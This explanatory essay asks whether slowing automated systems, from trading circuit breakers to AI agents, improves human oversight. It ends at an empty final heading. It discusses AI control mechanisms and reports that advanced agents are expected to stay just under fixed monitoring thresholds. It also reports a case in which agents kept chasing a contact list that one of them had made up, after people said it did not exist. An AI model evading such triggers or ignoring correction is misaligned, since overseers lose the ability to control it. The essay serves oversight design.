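# Does Deliberately Slowing Automated Agents Improve Human Oversight?

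## How automated trading outruns people, and the devices used to slow it

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other financial contracts, choosing the price, size and moment of each order without a person approving it. Schapiro, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told Congress in 2010 that estimates often put high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, at half or more of all US share volume (*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, 2010). A faulty program, or a sound one in unusual conditions, can do great damage before anyone notices. Exchanges and regulators have responded with throttles, which are rules or devices that delay, limit or stop an automated system's actions.

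Some people now propose slowing AI agents too, in the hope that humans can oversee them better. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Human oversight means that people notice what a system does, understand it, decide whether to step in, and are able to change the outcome. Markets have used throttles for almost forty years, but the devices differ widely in what they slow, by how much and for whose benefit, and some have nothing to do with oversight.

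### How an electronic market works

An exchange runs a computer, the matching engine, that receives orders and pairs buyers with sellers. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. If nobody on the other side will trade at that price, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's ranked list of waiting orders. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best orders in the book.

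*Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Rosenbaum's US appeals court ruling, gives a small example. A firm offers to sell 20 shares at $50.00 and at the same time bids $49.95 to buy. A customer orders 20 shares at $50.00, and the engine executes the trade. The five-cent gap between the firm's two prices is the spread. A firm that continuously posts both a bid and an offer is a market maker, and it profits from the spread.

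Orders waiting in the book supply liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price much. Liquidity can disappear quickly. Suppose the book holds bids for 1,000 shares at $49.95, 1,000 at $49.90, and nothing more until $45. A market order to sell 2,500 shares uses up the two upper bids and sells the last 500 shares at $45. The price has dropped almost 10 per cent, although nobody thinks the company is worth less. Market makers can cause such a drop by withdrawing their orders. Schapiro pointed out that a firm may program its algorithm to shut down when events stop matching the patterns it exploits, and that some high-frequency firms have no duty to stay in the market. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit US shares on 6 May 2010.

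Programs now do nearly all market making because there are so many prices to update. US exchanges list around 11,000 shares and funds but some 1.5 million options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date. When one share price moves, Rosenbaum notes, a market maker may have to revise hundreds or even thousands of option quotes.

### Microseconds and minutes

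Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. When a price moves on one exchange, a market maker's quotes on the others are out of date for at least that long. Rival programs race to trade against the stale quotes before the market maker can cancel them, a practice called latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using exchange message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show the losers as well as the winners. Races occurred about once a minute in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, and most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds.

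A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to realise that her king is in checkmate. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) applies this benchmark to a trader in danger of losing money. About 65,000 races of 10 microseconds each would fit into that time. The paper also found that the statistical pattern of very brief price spikes and crashes changed once they became shorter than human reaction times, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes. The grandmaster's figure understates the time a trader would need to act, because it covers only an expert recognising a familiar pattern, not working out a cause or choosing a response.

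Volume matters as well as speed. Schapiro described single firms making more than a million trades a day, or about 43 per second over a trading day of six and a half hours. Nobody can supervise that much trading by reading the trades one at a time.

### Halts and pauses

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading once a price has moved by a set amount. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes the broadest one in the United States, the market-wide halt, as part of making the current version permanent. Each day the exchanges set three triggers at 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. After a close at 5,000 points, the triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. If the index falls through the 7 or 13 per cent trigger before 3:25 p.m., trading in all US shares and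 options stops for 15 minutes. After 3:25 p.m. those two triggers have no effect. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

The halt is automatic, but people coordinate before and during it. On each of the four days in March 2020 when the 7 per cent trigger tripped, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing organisations before the index reached the threshold, and kept the line open until every security was trading again. Halt messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and the great majority of about 900,000 options series. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halt but did not stand. All S&P 500 companies resumed trading within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and the remaining securities within 30, so trading in some of them stopped for well over the nominal 15 minutes.

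Regulators have changed this rule several times. The 1988 version, which followed the crash of October 1987, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. When the breaker first tripped, in October 1997, its 350-point trigger was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. Regulators replaced points with percentages the next year, and the present levels date from 2012. A first-level halt now lasts 15 minutes instead of an hour, which leaves people less time to assess the situation.

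Limit Up-Limit Down applies to one security at a time. Under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint agreement that governs it, two central data processors calculate a reference price, the average of trades over the preceding five minutes, and replace it only when a new average differs by at least 1 per cent. Around it they draw a band:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For securities priced above $3, the percentage is 5 for shares in large companies and selected funds, and 10 for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies' shares double in the last 25 minutes of the day. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25 for most of the day.

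When a share's price is falling, the share enters a limit state once the lowest offer to sell anywhere in the national market reaches the edge of the band, here $23.75. Trading can continue at that price but not below it. If buyers take all the orders at the edge within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel them, normal trading resumes. If not, the exchange on which the company has its primary listing declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. Trading restarts with an auction. *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (Cao, Schwartz and Cizel, 2020) explains that the pause may last longer if buying and selling interest remains too lopsided to produce an acceptable price. The daytime rule gives the primary exchange one real choice, which arises when the best bid has dropped out of the band but the best offer has not reached its edge. The plan calls this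 a straddle state, and the exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

This two-stage design replaced a cruder 2010 circuit breaker for single stocks, which halted trading for five minutes after any price move of 10 per cent within five minutes and could be triggered by a single erroneous trade. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise distinguishes the purposes of the two newer stages. The limit state keeps a momentary gap in liquidity from causing a large price change, and the pause allows the price to move in response to real news.

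Pauses are much more common in bad months than in calm ones. Cao and colleagues found that 5.1 per cent of the roughly 4,400 shares listed on the two main US exchanges paused on a typical day in March 2020, or more than 200 shares a day, compared with 0.1 per cent in January. Even if five minutes is long enough for a person to examine one paused share, a small team could not have examined them all.

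The arrangement for night trading is looser and relies more on human judgement than the others, although most traders are asleep when it applies. US exchanges are moving to 23-hour trading, five days a week, as The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026) reports. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides fixed price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December 2026. The lower edge is 20 per cent below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper edge is 20 per cent above the higher. Very low-priced shares and leveraged funds get wider bands. When a share reaches an edge, the listing exchange must decide whether to halt it, since there is no automatic pause. A halt lasts for the rest of the night session.

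### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a small delay that an exchange adds to some or all orders. The standard example is at the US exchange IEX, where every incoming order passes through a coil of optical fibre that delays it by 350 microseconds. IEX's *The Speed Bump* gives the coil's present length as 44 miles. The delay needs no trigger or human operator. IEX receives price data from other exchanges without delay, so it can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader's order comes out of the coil. When a formula detects signs that a price is about to change, IEX also automatically moves some orders to a less exposed price.

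In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, Bollerman says the delay's first purpose is to protect customers' orders from traders who already know the price is stale. The delay, which Bollerman compares to a thousandth of a blink, is too short for a person to supervise anything.

Batch auctions are another way to reduce the advantage of speed. In continuous trading, the exchange handles orders one after another, so arriving a microsecond earlier can decide who gets the trade. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for an interval, from a fraction of a second to several minutes, and then matches them together at the single price that lets the most shares change hands. Suppose that during one interval buyers want 300 shares at up to $10.02 and 200 at up to $10.00, while sellers offer 200 at $9.97 or more and 300 at $10.00 or more. All 500 shares trade at $10.00, even those whose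 buyers would have paid $10.02, and it makes no difference which order arrived first. The exchange sets the interval in advance, and the auction runs automatically when the interval ends. The auctions that reopen trading after a pause match orders in the same way but run only when needed.

### Limits and kill switches

The remaining throttles act on a particular firm or program and can operate while the market around it trades normally.

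An order-rate limit caps how many orders or other actions a system may send in a given time, such as one second. Software at the firm or at the exchange's entry point counts messages and rejects or queues any beyond the cap. The restriction lifts as soon as the count drops, often in the next second, and it can take effect without anyone noticing.

Pre-set limits cap size rather than frequency. They apply to the number of shares in one order, the position a program has built up, or the money it has lost. Orders that would breach a limit are blocked before they reach the market, until the position shrinks or someone with authority raises the limit. After the 2010 crash, Schapiro listed measures that included filters for erroneous orders, caps on order size, and collars on the prices at which market orders can trade. The SEC had already proposed that January to make brokers run such checks on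 every customer's orders, because some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier with no effective check. It adopted the rule later that year. Firms might resist these checks because, as Schapiro also noted, each one slows the trading program.

A kill switch stops a trading system at once and cancels its open orders. A person at the trading firm, its broker or the exchange may trigger it, or a program may do so when a loss or an error count exceeds a set limit. The system then stays off until someone restores it. A kill switch cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. If the system has bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake, the firm still owns them and bears the risk that their price will fall.

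### What oversight takes

People have to complete four steps before they can change what an automated system does, and each step takes time.

Noticing means that something, such as an alarm, a strange price or a call from another firm, brings the problem to a person's attention. Understanding means finding out what kind of problem it is. Bad news, a thin order book and a broken program can all produce the same falling price, but they call for different responses. This step can take much longer than any trading halt. Five days after the crash of May 2010, Schapiro told Congress that the SEC still could not point to a single cause, and its staff had more than 17 million trades from one hour to sort through. Deciding involves weighing the harm of stopping wrongly against the harm of stopping late, and finding someone with the authority to choose. Stopping lasts from the decision until the system's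 actions cease.

A simple relation connects the steps to the damage:

H ≈ r × (N + U + D + S)

H is the total harm, r is the harm done per minute, and N, U, D and S are the minutes spent noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping. The relation is approximate because r is rarely constant. When losses accelerate, stopping a minute sooner prevents more harm than the average minute causes, and rebounding prices reverse some of the harm.

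In a hypothetical case, a faulty program loses $1 million a minute, and its owners need 2 minutes to notice the fault, 5 to understand it, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the program, for a total loss of $10 million. The table shows how each throttle would change that figure, assuming that any halt or pause begins one minute after the fault and stops the losses.

| Throttle | What it changes | Harm |
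|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 million |
| Market-wide halt, 15 minutes | Ends N early; r is zero while people work through the other steps | $1 million |
| Single-stock pause, 5 minutes | The same, but the pause covers only U | $4 million |
| Speed bump, 350 microseconds | Nothing on a human scale | $10 million |
| Batch auction, every second | Nothing on a human scale | $10 million |
| Order-rate limit that halves the losses | Halves r | $5 million |
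| Pre-set loss limit of $500,000 | Caps H directly | $0.5 million |
| Manual kill switch that works in a second | Cuts S almost to zero | $9 million |

These numbers depend on the assumptions, but some conclusions would hold under different ones. A manual kill switch shortens only the last step, so if staff spend most of their time working out what is wrong, a faster switch saves little time. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. A trading halt helps if it lasts long enough for staff to finish the remaining steps. However, market-wide halts are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, so a program that ruins its owner without moving the index won't trigger one.

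Order-rate limits can delay the detection of a fault. If staff notice the fault only when losses reach $2 million, halving the rate of loss doubles the time they take to notice, and the total loss is $6 million rather than $5 million. Pre-set limits perform best in the table, but no one exercises oversight when they take effect. A person made the judgement beforehand by choosing the number, so the protection depends on how well they chose it.

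### Three ways in which slowing might help

A throttle can do good for three quite different reasons, and only one of them is oversight.

A trading halt may give people time to understand the situation better and act differently as a result. In its 2022 order, the SEC describes market-wide halts as an opportunity to assess market conditions and stress. Schapiro had likewise wanted single-stock pauses to be long enough for traders to assess trading conditions or the operation of their algorithms.

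A trading halt may give buyers and sellers time to return and refill an empty order book. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's short guide for investors, describes halts in similar terms, tying them to price falls that may exhaust liquidity. People might supply the missing orders, but programs could also do so without anyone understanding what had happened. Even involving a person does not guarantee oversight. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a device that switched a stock from automatic to manual trading after its price moved by roughly 1 to 3 per cent within 30 seconds. A market maker on the exchange then looked for additional orders, but that person's task was to find liquidity, not to check whether the machines were behaving properly.

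Slowing automated trading may instead make competition between machines fairer. Speed bumps and frequent batch auctions reduce the reward for being a few microseconds faster, and market makers who worry less about stale quotes can offer tighter spreads. Investors may benefit from this every day, even if people supervise the programs no better than before.

Each of the three reasons for slowing trading needs different evidence. Narrower spreads can show that a fairer race has helped the market, and a fuller order book after a pause suggests that buyers and sellers came back. To show that a throttle improved oversight, a study would have to find that people detected faults, corrected decisions or stopped systems when they would otherwise have failed to do so or acted too late.

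## The case for slowing machines to a pace people can follow

The idea of pausing automated trading so that people can catch up goes back to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. President Reagan's Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, found that bad economic news started the fall and portfolio insurance accelerated it. Portfolio insurance is a strategy in which funds follow a formula to sell more as prices drop, whether or not the price is still reasonable. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion through index futures, which are contracts on the future level of a share index. Other traders expected this selling and sold first. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value over four trading days, although only 3 per cent of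 them changed hands.

### Why the Brady report wanted planned halts

The task force's Brady report recommended circuit breakers that would stop trading in shares, options and futures together.

One reason for a halt was credit, since firms would have time to settle up and check that everyone could still pay. On 20 October 1987 some clearing houses, which collect and pass on payments between traders, had paid late, and rumours of failures made lenders hesitate. The task force concluded that the problem was an overly complicated payment system, not insolvent firms. If trading stops for long enough, people can find out whether late payments mean that firms are insolvent.

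A halt would also give traders time to evaluate the situation and exchanges time to publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract investors looking for bargains.

The last reason was that halts could change how funds behaved before a crash. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could sell enormous amounts quickly, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". If funds knew that trading would stop after a large fall, they would find it harder to trust strategies that depended on selling quickly. This benefit does not require any supervision during the halt.

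The task force accepted that halts can trap investors in positions they want to leave and disrupt their hedging, but argued that a violent market stops anyway. In October 1987 the New York Stock Exchange's order system clogged, telephone lines jammed, and some market makers became hard to reach. Regulators could plan halts in advance or leave investors to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers* (1998) gives the same reason, describing the 1988 rules as a way to replace improvised, destabilising halts with orderly ones.

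The Brady report also called for one agency to coordinate halts, because stopping one market can damage another. When the order system failed in 1987, traders could no longer buy futures and sell the matching shares to profit from a price gap. Without those buyers, futures fell further below the value of the shares, and the gap then pulled share prices down. The report called for better records too, because the stock exchanges had no system that showed which customer was behind each trade. Officials could not have worked out who was selling, however long the market stayed shut.

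### Why buyers stay away from a falling market

Three economists on the task force's staff, Bruce Greenwald, Jeremy Stein and Albert Kyle, later published on the theory. Stein and Greenwald explained the reasoning behind the recommendations in *The Task Force Report* (1988). Kyle argued the same year, in *Trading Halts and Price Limits*, that suspending trading calms a market and helps resolve its tensions. Greenwald and Stein then gave a formal account in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991).

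Greenwald and Stein wanted to explain why bargain hunters fail to stop a crash. If a share worth $50 falls to $45 only because somebody has to sell, investors who know its worth should buy it. In the models, these investors hold back because they cannot tell what price they will end up paying, a problem Greenwald and Stein call "transactional risk."

Some invented numbers show how this works. Funds have to sell 20,000 shares worth $50 each, and every bargain hunter is willing to buy 1,000 shares for each dollar that the price falls below $50. If *n* bargain hunters respond and all of them know the situation, the shares sell at:

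price = $50 − 20,000 / (1,000 × *n*)

With 20 buyers the price is $49 and each takes 1,000 shares. With four buyers it is $45 and each takes 5,000.

In a fast market, however, a buyer has to order before knowing how many others have. An order for 5,000 shares makes sense if only four buyers respond. If 20 respond with orders that size, they are trying to buy 100,000 shares when only 20,000 are for sale, and the price jumps above $50. To avoid overpaying, each buyer orders just 1,000. If only four buyers then respond, they take 4,000 shares. The funds must push the price well below $45 to sell the other 16,000, so the buyers' sensible caution makes the crash worse.

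Limit orders solve only part of the problem, because they are likely to execute when prices are falling on bad news the buyer has not seen. Greenwald and Stein conclude that neither market orders nor limit orders let traders take account of all the information needed to reach the price that balances supply and demand.

A halt can supply some of that information. The exchange publishes the imbalance, and buyers revise their orders before any trade. Four buyers who see that nobody else has come will order 5,000 shares each, and the price settles at $45. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) summarise the mechanism in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*: traders learn about the imbalance, their risk falls, and the price can adjust.

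If the halt also gave 16 more buyers time to notice the bargain, the price would recover to $49. That increase in buyers matters to anyone who hopes a pause will bring people back. But *Still in Search for Answers* (Tooma, 2005) points out that Greenwald and Stein's model treats the number of buyers who respond as random and does not include how a halt would change it.

The theory therefore supports halts in which the exchange collects orders and shows traders the result, because a pause without new information would leave buyers almost as uncertain as before. The theory concerns the return of liquidity, not oversight. Greenwald and Stein claimed only that properly designed circuit breakers may help a market absorb large amounts of selling.

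Later theorists have compared crashes to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers the standard tool for containing such runs in securities markets, but also "ill-understood and understudied".

### From trading halts to AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI. They consider a future in which many agents delegate tasks to one another and buy one another's services, so that the group can do things no single agent can. They propose keeping these agents in a controlled market with its own circuit breakers. Monitoring software would look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents creating new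 tools unusually fast.

The response would depend on how severe the problem was. At the lowest level, the market would charge certain fast-moving agents more for each transaction or limit how many requests they could send. At the highest, it would pause all non-essential activity by every agent.

A 15-minute market-wide halt on a stock exchange ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has worked out what went wrong. Under the DeepMind proposal, a halt automatically refers the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only once the analysis has identified what kind of anomaly it is and, if necessary, the danger is under control. This makes it better suited to oversight than a trading halt, but also potentially much more expensive, because nobody can know in advance when it will end.

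*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more work than people can check. Reviewers start to trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. An organisation can reach this state long before a failure reveals it.

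One proposed remedy is to limit each person's review load, with a separate limit for each level of risk. Above that limit, the organisation would have to delay the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It would also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The planted errors are especially useful because they can show that a limit is too high even when the queue is short.

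### One reviewer and thirty actions an hour

Suppose an agent proposes 30 actions an hour, such as payments to suppliers, and a person needs four minutes to review each one. The agent creates two hours of review work every hour. One reviewer can handle 15 actions an hour, so with no throttle the queue grows by 15 an hour:

queue after *t* hours = (30 − 15) × *t*

By the end of an eight-hour day, 120 actions are waiting, and the reviewer will need another eight working hours to reach the last one. If the agent needs approval before it acts, many of its proposals will be out of date by the time the reviewer approves them. If it acts without waiting, the reviewer will be checking payments that have already gone out. The reviewer could also try to keep up by spending two minutes on each action, half the time a proper check takes.

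A throttle that limits the agent to 15 evenly spaced proposals an hour removes the queue. An agent that has to wait for approval can complete only 15 actions an hour anyway, so the throttle shortens the wait without reducing output. Output is lower only in comparison with an agent that acts unchecked.

The table shows the position after eight hours.

| Arrangement | Proposed | Reviewed | Still waiting | Carried out without prior review |
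|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle, agent waits for approval | 240 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| No throttle, agent does not wait | 240 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Throttle at 15 an hour | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Review of risky actions only (one in five) | 240 | 48 | 0 | 192 |

In practice the limit should be lower than 15. If proposals arrive at random moments, a reviewer with no spare capacity can never make up for the minutes lost in quiet spells, and a queue builds up. For random arrivals and a fixed review time, queueing theory gives:

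average wait in hours = (arrivals ÷ capacity) / (2 × (capacity − arrivals))

If each review takes four minutes, slowing proposals from 14 an hour to 12 cuts the average wait from 28 minutes to eight and leaves the reviewer 12 minutes free each hour.

Reid and colleagues also suggest sending people only the actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain, and letting automatic rules handle the rest. If one action in five is risky, the reviewer has six to check each hour, which takes 24 minutes, and the agent can run at full speed. This looks like the best arrangement in the example if the rules sort actions accurately. If they wrongly classify one risky action in ten as safe, about five risky actions a day go through without review. The reviewer could use the remaining 36 minutes of each hour to check nine of the 24 supposedly safe actions, but would catch only some of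 the mistakes, and only after the agent had acted. A throttle is easier to justify when most actions are risky or when nobody can tell in advance which ones are.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for slowing machines assumes that people will use the time. Goldstein and Kavajecz found in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* that traders with limit orders mostly stayed inactive or withdrew during the market-wide halt of October 1997. Extra time may not be enough even when people understand the problem. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 and spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had made up. Although people repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search. Slowing the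 agents would not have helped much, because people had already spotted the mistake. They needed to stop the agents sooner, and the framework accordingly recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions.

The argument also holds only if the prospect of a pause does not make behaviour worse. Traders who fear being trapped by a halt may sell early, an objection developed by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam in 1994. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced AI agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold instead, for instance by spreading out a burst of transactions, and therefore recommend hidden triggers that change over time. But hidden triggers would weaken one of the benefits anticipated in the Brady report, because a halt can discourage reckless strategies in advance only if people know when to expect it.

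Finally, the activity must not continue somewhere else. The Brady report recommended coordinated halts for this reason, and AI agents make coordination harder because they can delegate tasks to other agents, which may carry on unnoticed after an organisation shuts down the first. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, and that agents have time limits in case the signal fails to arrive. These measures work inside one organisation. A company cannot pause its suppliers' or customers' agents unless they have agreed to common rules, and on the open internet no central authority could order all agents to stop.

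## The case against: harmful pauses and people who are still too slow

Some economists argue that traders who expect a pause will act before it starts, which can deepen the price fall the pause is meant to contain. Other critics doubt that people could use the extra time gained by slowing machines down, because the machines would have to be enormously slower before anyone could follow them. These critics would let automatic limits act first and have people set the limits beforehand and review them afterwards.

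### How the prospect of a halt can cause a rush

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled how the prospect of a trading halt affects trading beforehand. In the model, traders who fear that a halt will shut them out trade early, at a worse time than they would otherwise have chosen. If they are selling, their extra orders push the price towards the trigger, which economists call the magnet effect. The halt rule can therefore make prices more variable and enlarge the fall.

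A small example with invented numbers shows the logic. A shareholder can sell now and lose 2. If the shareholder waits and no halt comes, the loss is zero. If a halt comes first, the shareholder cannot get out in time and loses 10. Where *p* is the chance of a halt:

expected loss from waiting = 10 × *p*

Selling costs 2 for certain, so it pays when 10 × *p* is more than 2, that is, when the chance of a halt is more than one in five.

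Each sale also lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which affects everyone else's decision about whether to sell. Suppose there are 50 such shareholders, the chance of a halt is 10 per cent if none of them sells, and each sale adds one percentage point.

| Others who have sold | Chance of a halt | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | Wait |
| 5 | 15% | 1.5 | Wait |
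| 10 | 20% | 2.0 | Either |
| 15 | 25% | 2.5 | Sell |
| 49 | 59% | 5.9 | Sell |

Each of the 50 shareholders should wait if they expect all the others to wait, and sell if they expect all the others to sell. Together they expect to lose 50 if everyone waits, and they lose 100 if everyone sells. Eleven shareholders who simply need cash could tip the other 39 from waiting to selling, although nobody has learned anything bad about the company. Without the halt rule, none of them would have this reason to hurry. Bongaerts and colleagues likewise conclude that a badly calibrated circuit breaker can cause a run instead of containing one.

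In the example, selling early pays only when the chance of a halt exceeds the cost of selling now divided by the cost of being stuck. If an hour's halt costs a trapped shareholder 10 and the cost is proportional to time, a 15-minute halt costs 2.5, and the threshold is 80 per cent. Short halts therefore give traders little reason to rush, but they are awkward for anyone who wants pauses for oversight, because they also give people little time to work out what has gone wrong.

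One way to discourage rushing is to make halts harder to predict. Subrahmanyam suggested this in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a 2012 review for the British government. Officials would have the power to stop trading but would rarely use it, so traders would find it harder to time their sales. Officials could also consider why a price was falling, whereas an automatic trigger responds only to the size of the fall.

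Unpredictable halts might also protect small investors, as Subrahmanyam (1997) argued in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*. A trader with valuable private information would normally place one large order before the information went stale. If a large order might trigger a halt, the trader places smaller ones instead. Market makers lose money to better-informed traders, so they widen the spread on small orders, and ordinary investors pay more. Making the halting rule partly random reduces this effect.

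The 2012 review concedes that investors may think halts are arbitrary if officials decide when to impose them. Officials would also have to notice a crash and decide whether to halt trading before it was over. On 6 May 2010, US markets fell more than 5 per cent and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour.

### Other costs, and the limits of the objection

A halt also removes the market price, which people use to judge what a share is worth. If the price was falling because of real bad news, a halt only delays the fall. The economist Eugene Fama made this argument about price limits in 1989, and Subrahmanyam's review repeats it.

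Traders may draw the wrong conclusions during a trading halt. *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2002), a follow-up by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, studied laboratory markets where some trading periods contained no private information. Halts failed to moderate unwarranted price movements in those periods, possibly because traders wrongly assumed that someone else had private information.

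In *Harmonized circuit breakers*, a second review for the British government, Subrahmanyam (2012) warns that investors who rely on a circuit breaker may become complacent and stop monitoring their own systems. A throttle on automated agents could similarly reduce the human supervision it is meant to improve.

The same review considerably limits the rushing objection. Traders can rush towards a halt only if they see it coming. A faulty algorithm that suddenly moves the market gives them no warning, so Subrahmanyam thinks it unlikely to set off a magnet effect. The danger is greater in a long slide, when everyone can watch the index approach its trigger. The review ends by cautiously supporting breakers that have wide triggers, last no more than about an hour, cover every exchange at once and reopen by matching the accumulated orders together. Subrahmanyam, the economist best known for the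 objection, thus accepts halts for roughly the kind of emergency in which people most want to stop a machine.

Rushing doesn't necessarily distort prices either. In their earlier experiment, Ackert and colleagues found that the threat of a closure made people trade sooner but did not push prices further from the asset's expected value.

The objection also applies only weakly to throttles on a single program. When a firm's own loss limit shuts down its program, every other trader can still sell, so they have no reason to hurry. Many of those who think people are too slow favour this kind of limit.

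### Why people may be too slow at any tolerable speed

The firms Schapiro described each make a million trades a day, or about 43 a second. If a person needed only ten seconds to check each trade, such a firm would need about 430 people checking at once. The table shows how much it would have to slow down to manage with fewer.

| Slowdown | Trades a day | People checking at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | About 430 |
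| 10 times | 100,000 | About 43 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 5 |
| About 430 times | 2,300 | 1 |

No firm would choose to give up more than 99 per cent of its trades, and one that did so alone would lose the business to faster rivals. A brief fixed delay would not help the checkers, because the firm could send just as many orders, each arriving a moment later.

Supervisors do not have to check every trade. One person can watch a firm's total position and its running profit or loss, and slowing the program might give that person longer to react. The arithmetic rules out human approval of each action, but people might still be able to supervise the totals.

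*Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech (Breeden, 2026), extends the point to AI agents. Breeden says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. Agents may soon devise and execute trading strategies, make payments and shop on a customer's behalf. Existing financial rules were written without such agents in mind, and Breeden thinks it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop, taking part in the decision, every time an agent acts.

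Breeden calls for better governance and accountability but does not go as far as recommending that machines supervise themselves. She also suggests investigating market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. The Bank is also experimenting with simulated AI traders to learn which design features lead them to herd, or copy one another.

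The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2024) are more pessimistic about the time available. In their theoretical model of AI and financial stability, AI makes crises faster and more severe. AI systems process information better and faster than people do, and they draw on common data. They also face strategic complementarities, meaning that when one bank's system sells, for example, the others have more reason to sell too. AI thereby worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready buyers.

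According to Danielsson's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* in World Commerce Review, events that used to unfold over days or weeks can now play out in minutes or hours, leaving officials almost no time to intervene. This is a rough forecast about markets run by AI, supported by a model and reasoning about incentives, not measurements of past crises. If it is right, a 15-minute halt would be long compared with the crisis but would still give officials far less time than the days they once had.

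Danielsson does not think the authorities can slow the move towards autonomous AI. Danielsson and Uthemann instead propose making the authorities faster. Central banks and regulators would build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, monitor how firms use AI, and set up automatic crisis facilities. These facilities support markets in an emergency, for example by lending to firms that have run short of cash. VoxEU's *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* also calls for facilities that respond at machine speed. People would set the terms before a crisis, so that support could arrive without waiting for a meeting.

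### What the law expects of human overseers

European law relies on people being able to keep up with AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

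Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that these requirements fit AI agents badly. Article 14 presupposes that overseers can understand a system's behaviour as it happens and can stop it or reverse its actions. But agents work at superhuman speed and scale, often alongside other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. Close oversight is also expensive and defeats much of the purpose of using an agent that works on its own.

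They also find a gap in how the Act divides duties. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it for oversight and specify suitable measures. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act does not clearly require the organisation to carry out the provider's measures. An agent could therefore have a well-designed stop button without anyone watching closely enough to use it.

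Slowing an agent would make it easier to follow in real time, which could answer part of this criticism. It would help less if people cannot interpret the agent's reasoning at any speed, and it would not fix an organisation's failure to give its overseers proper tools.

### Letting automatic limits act first

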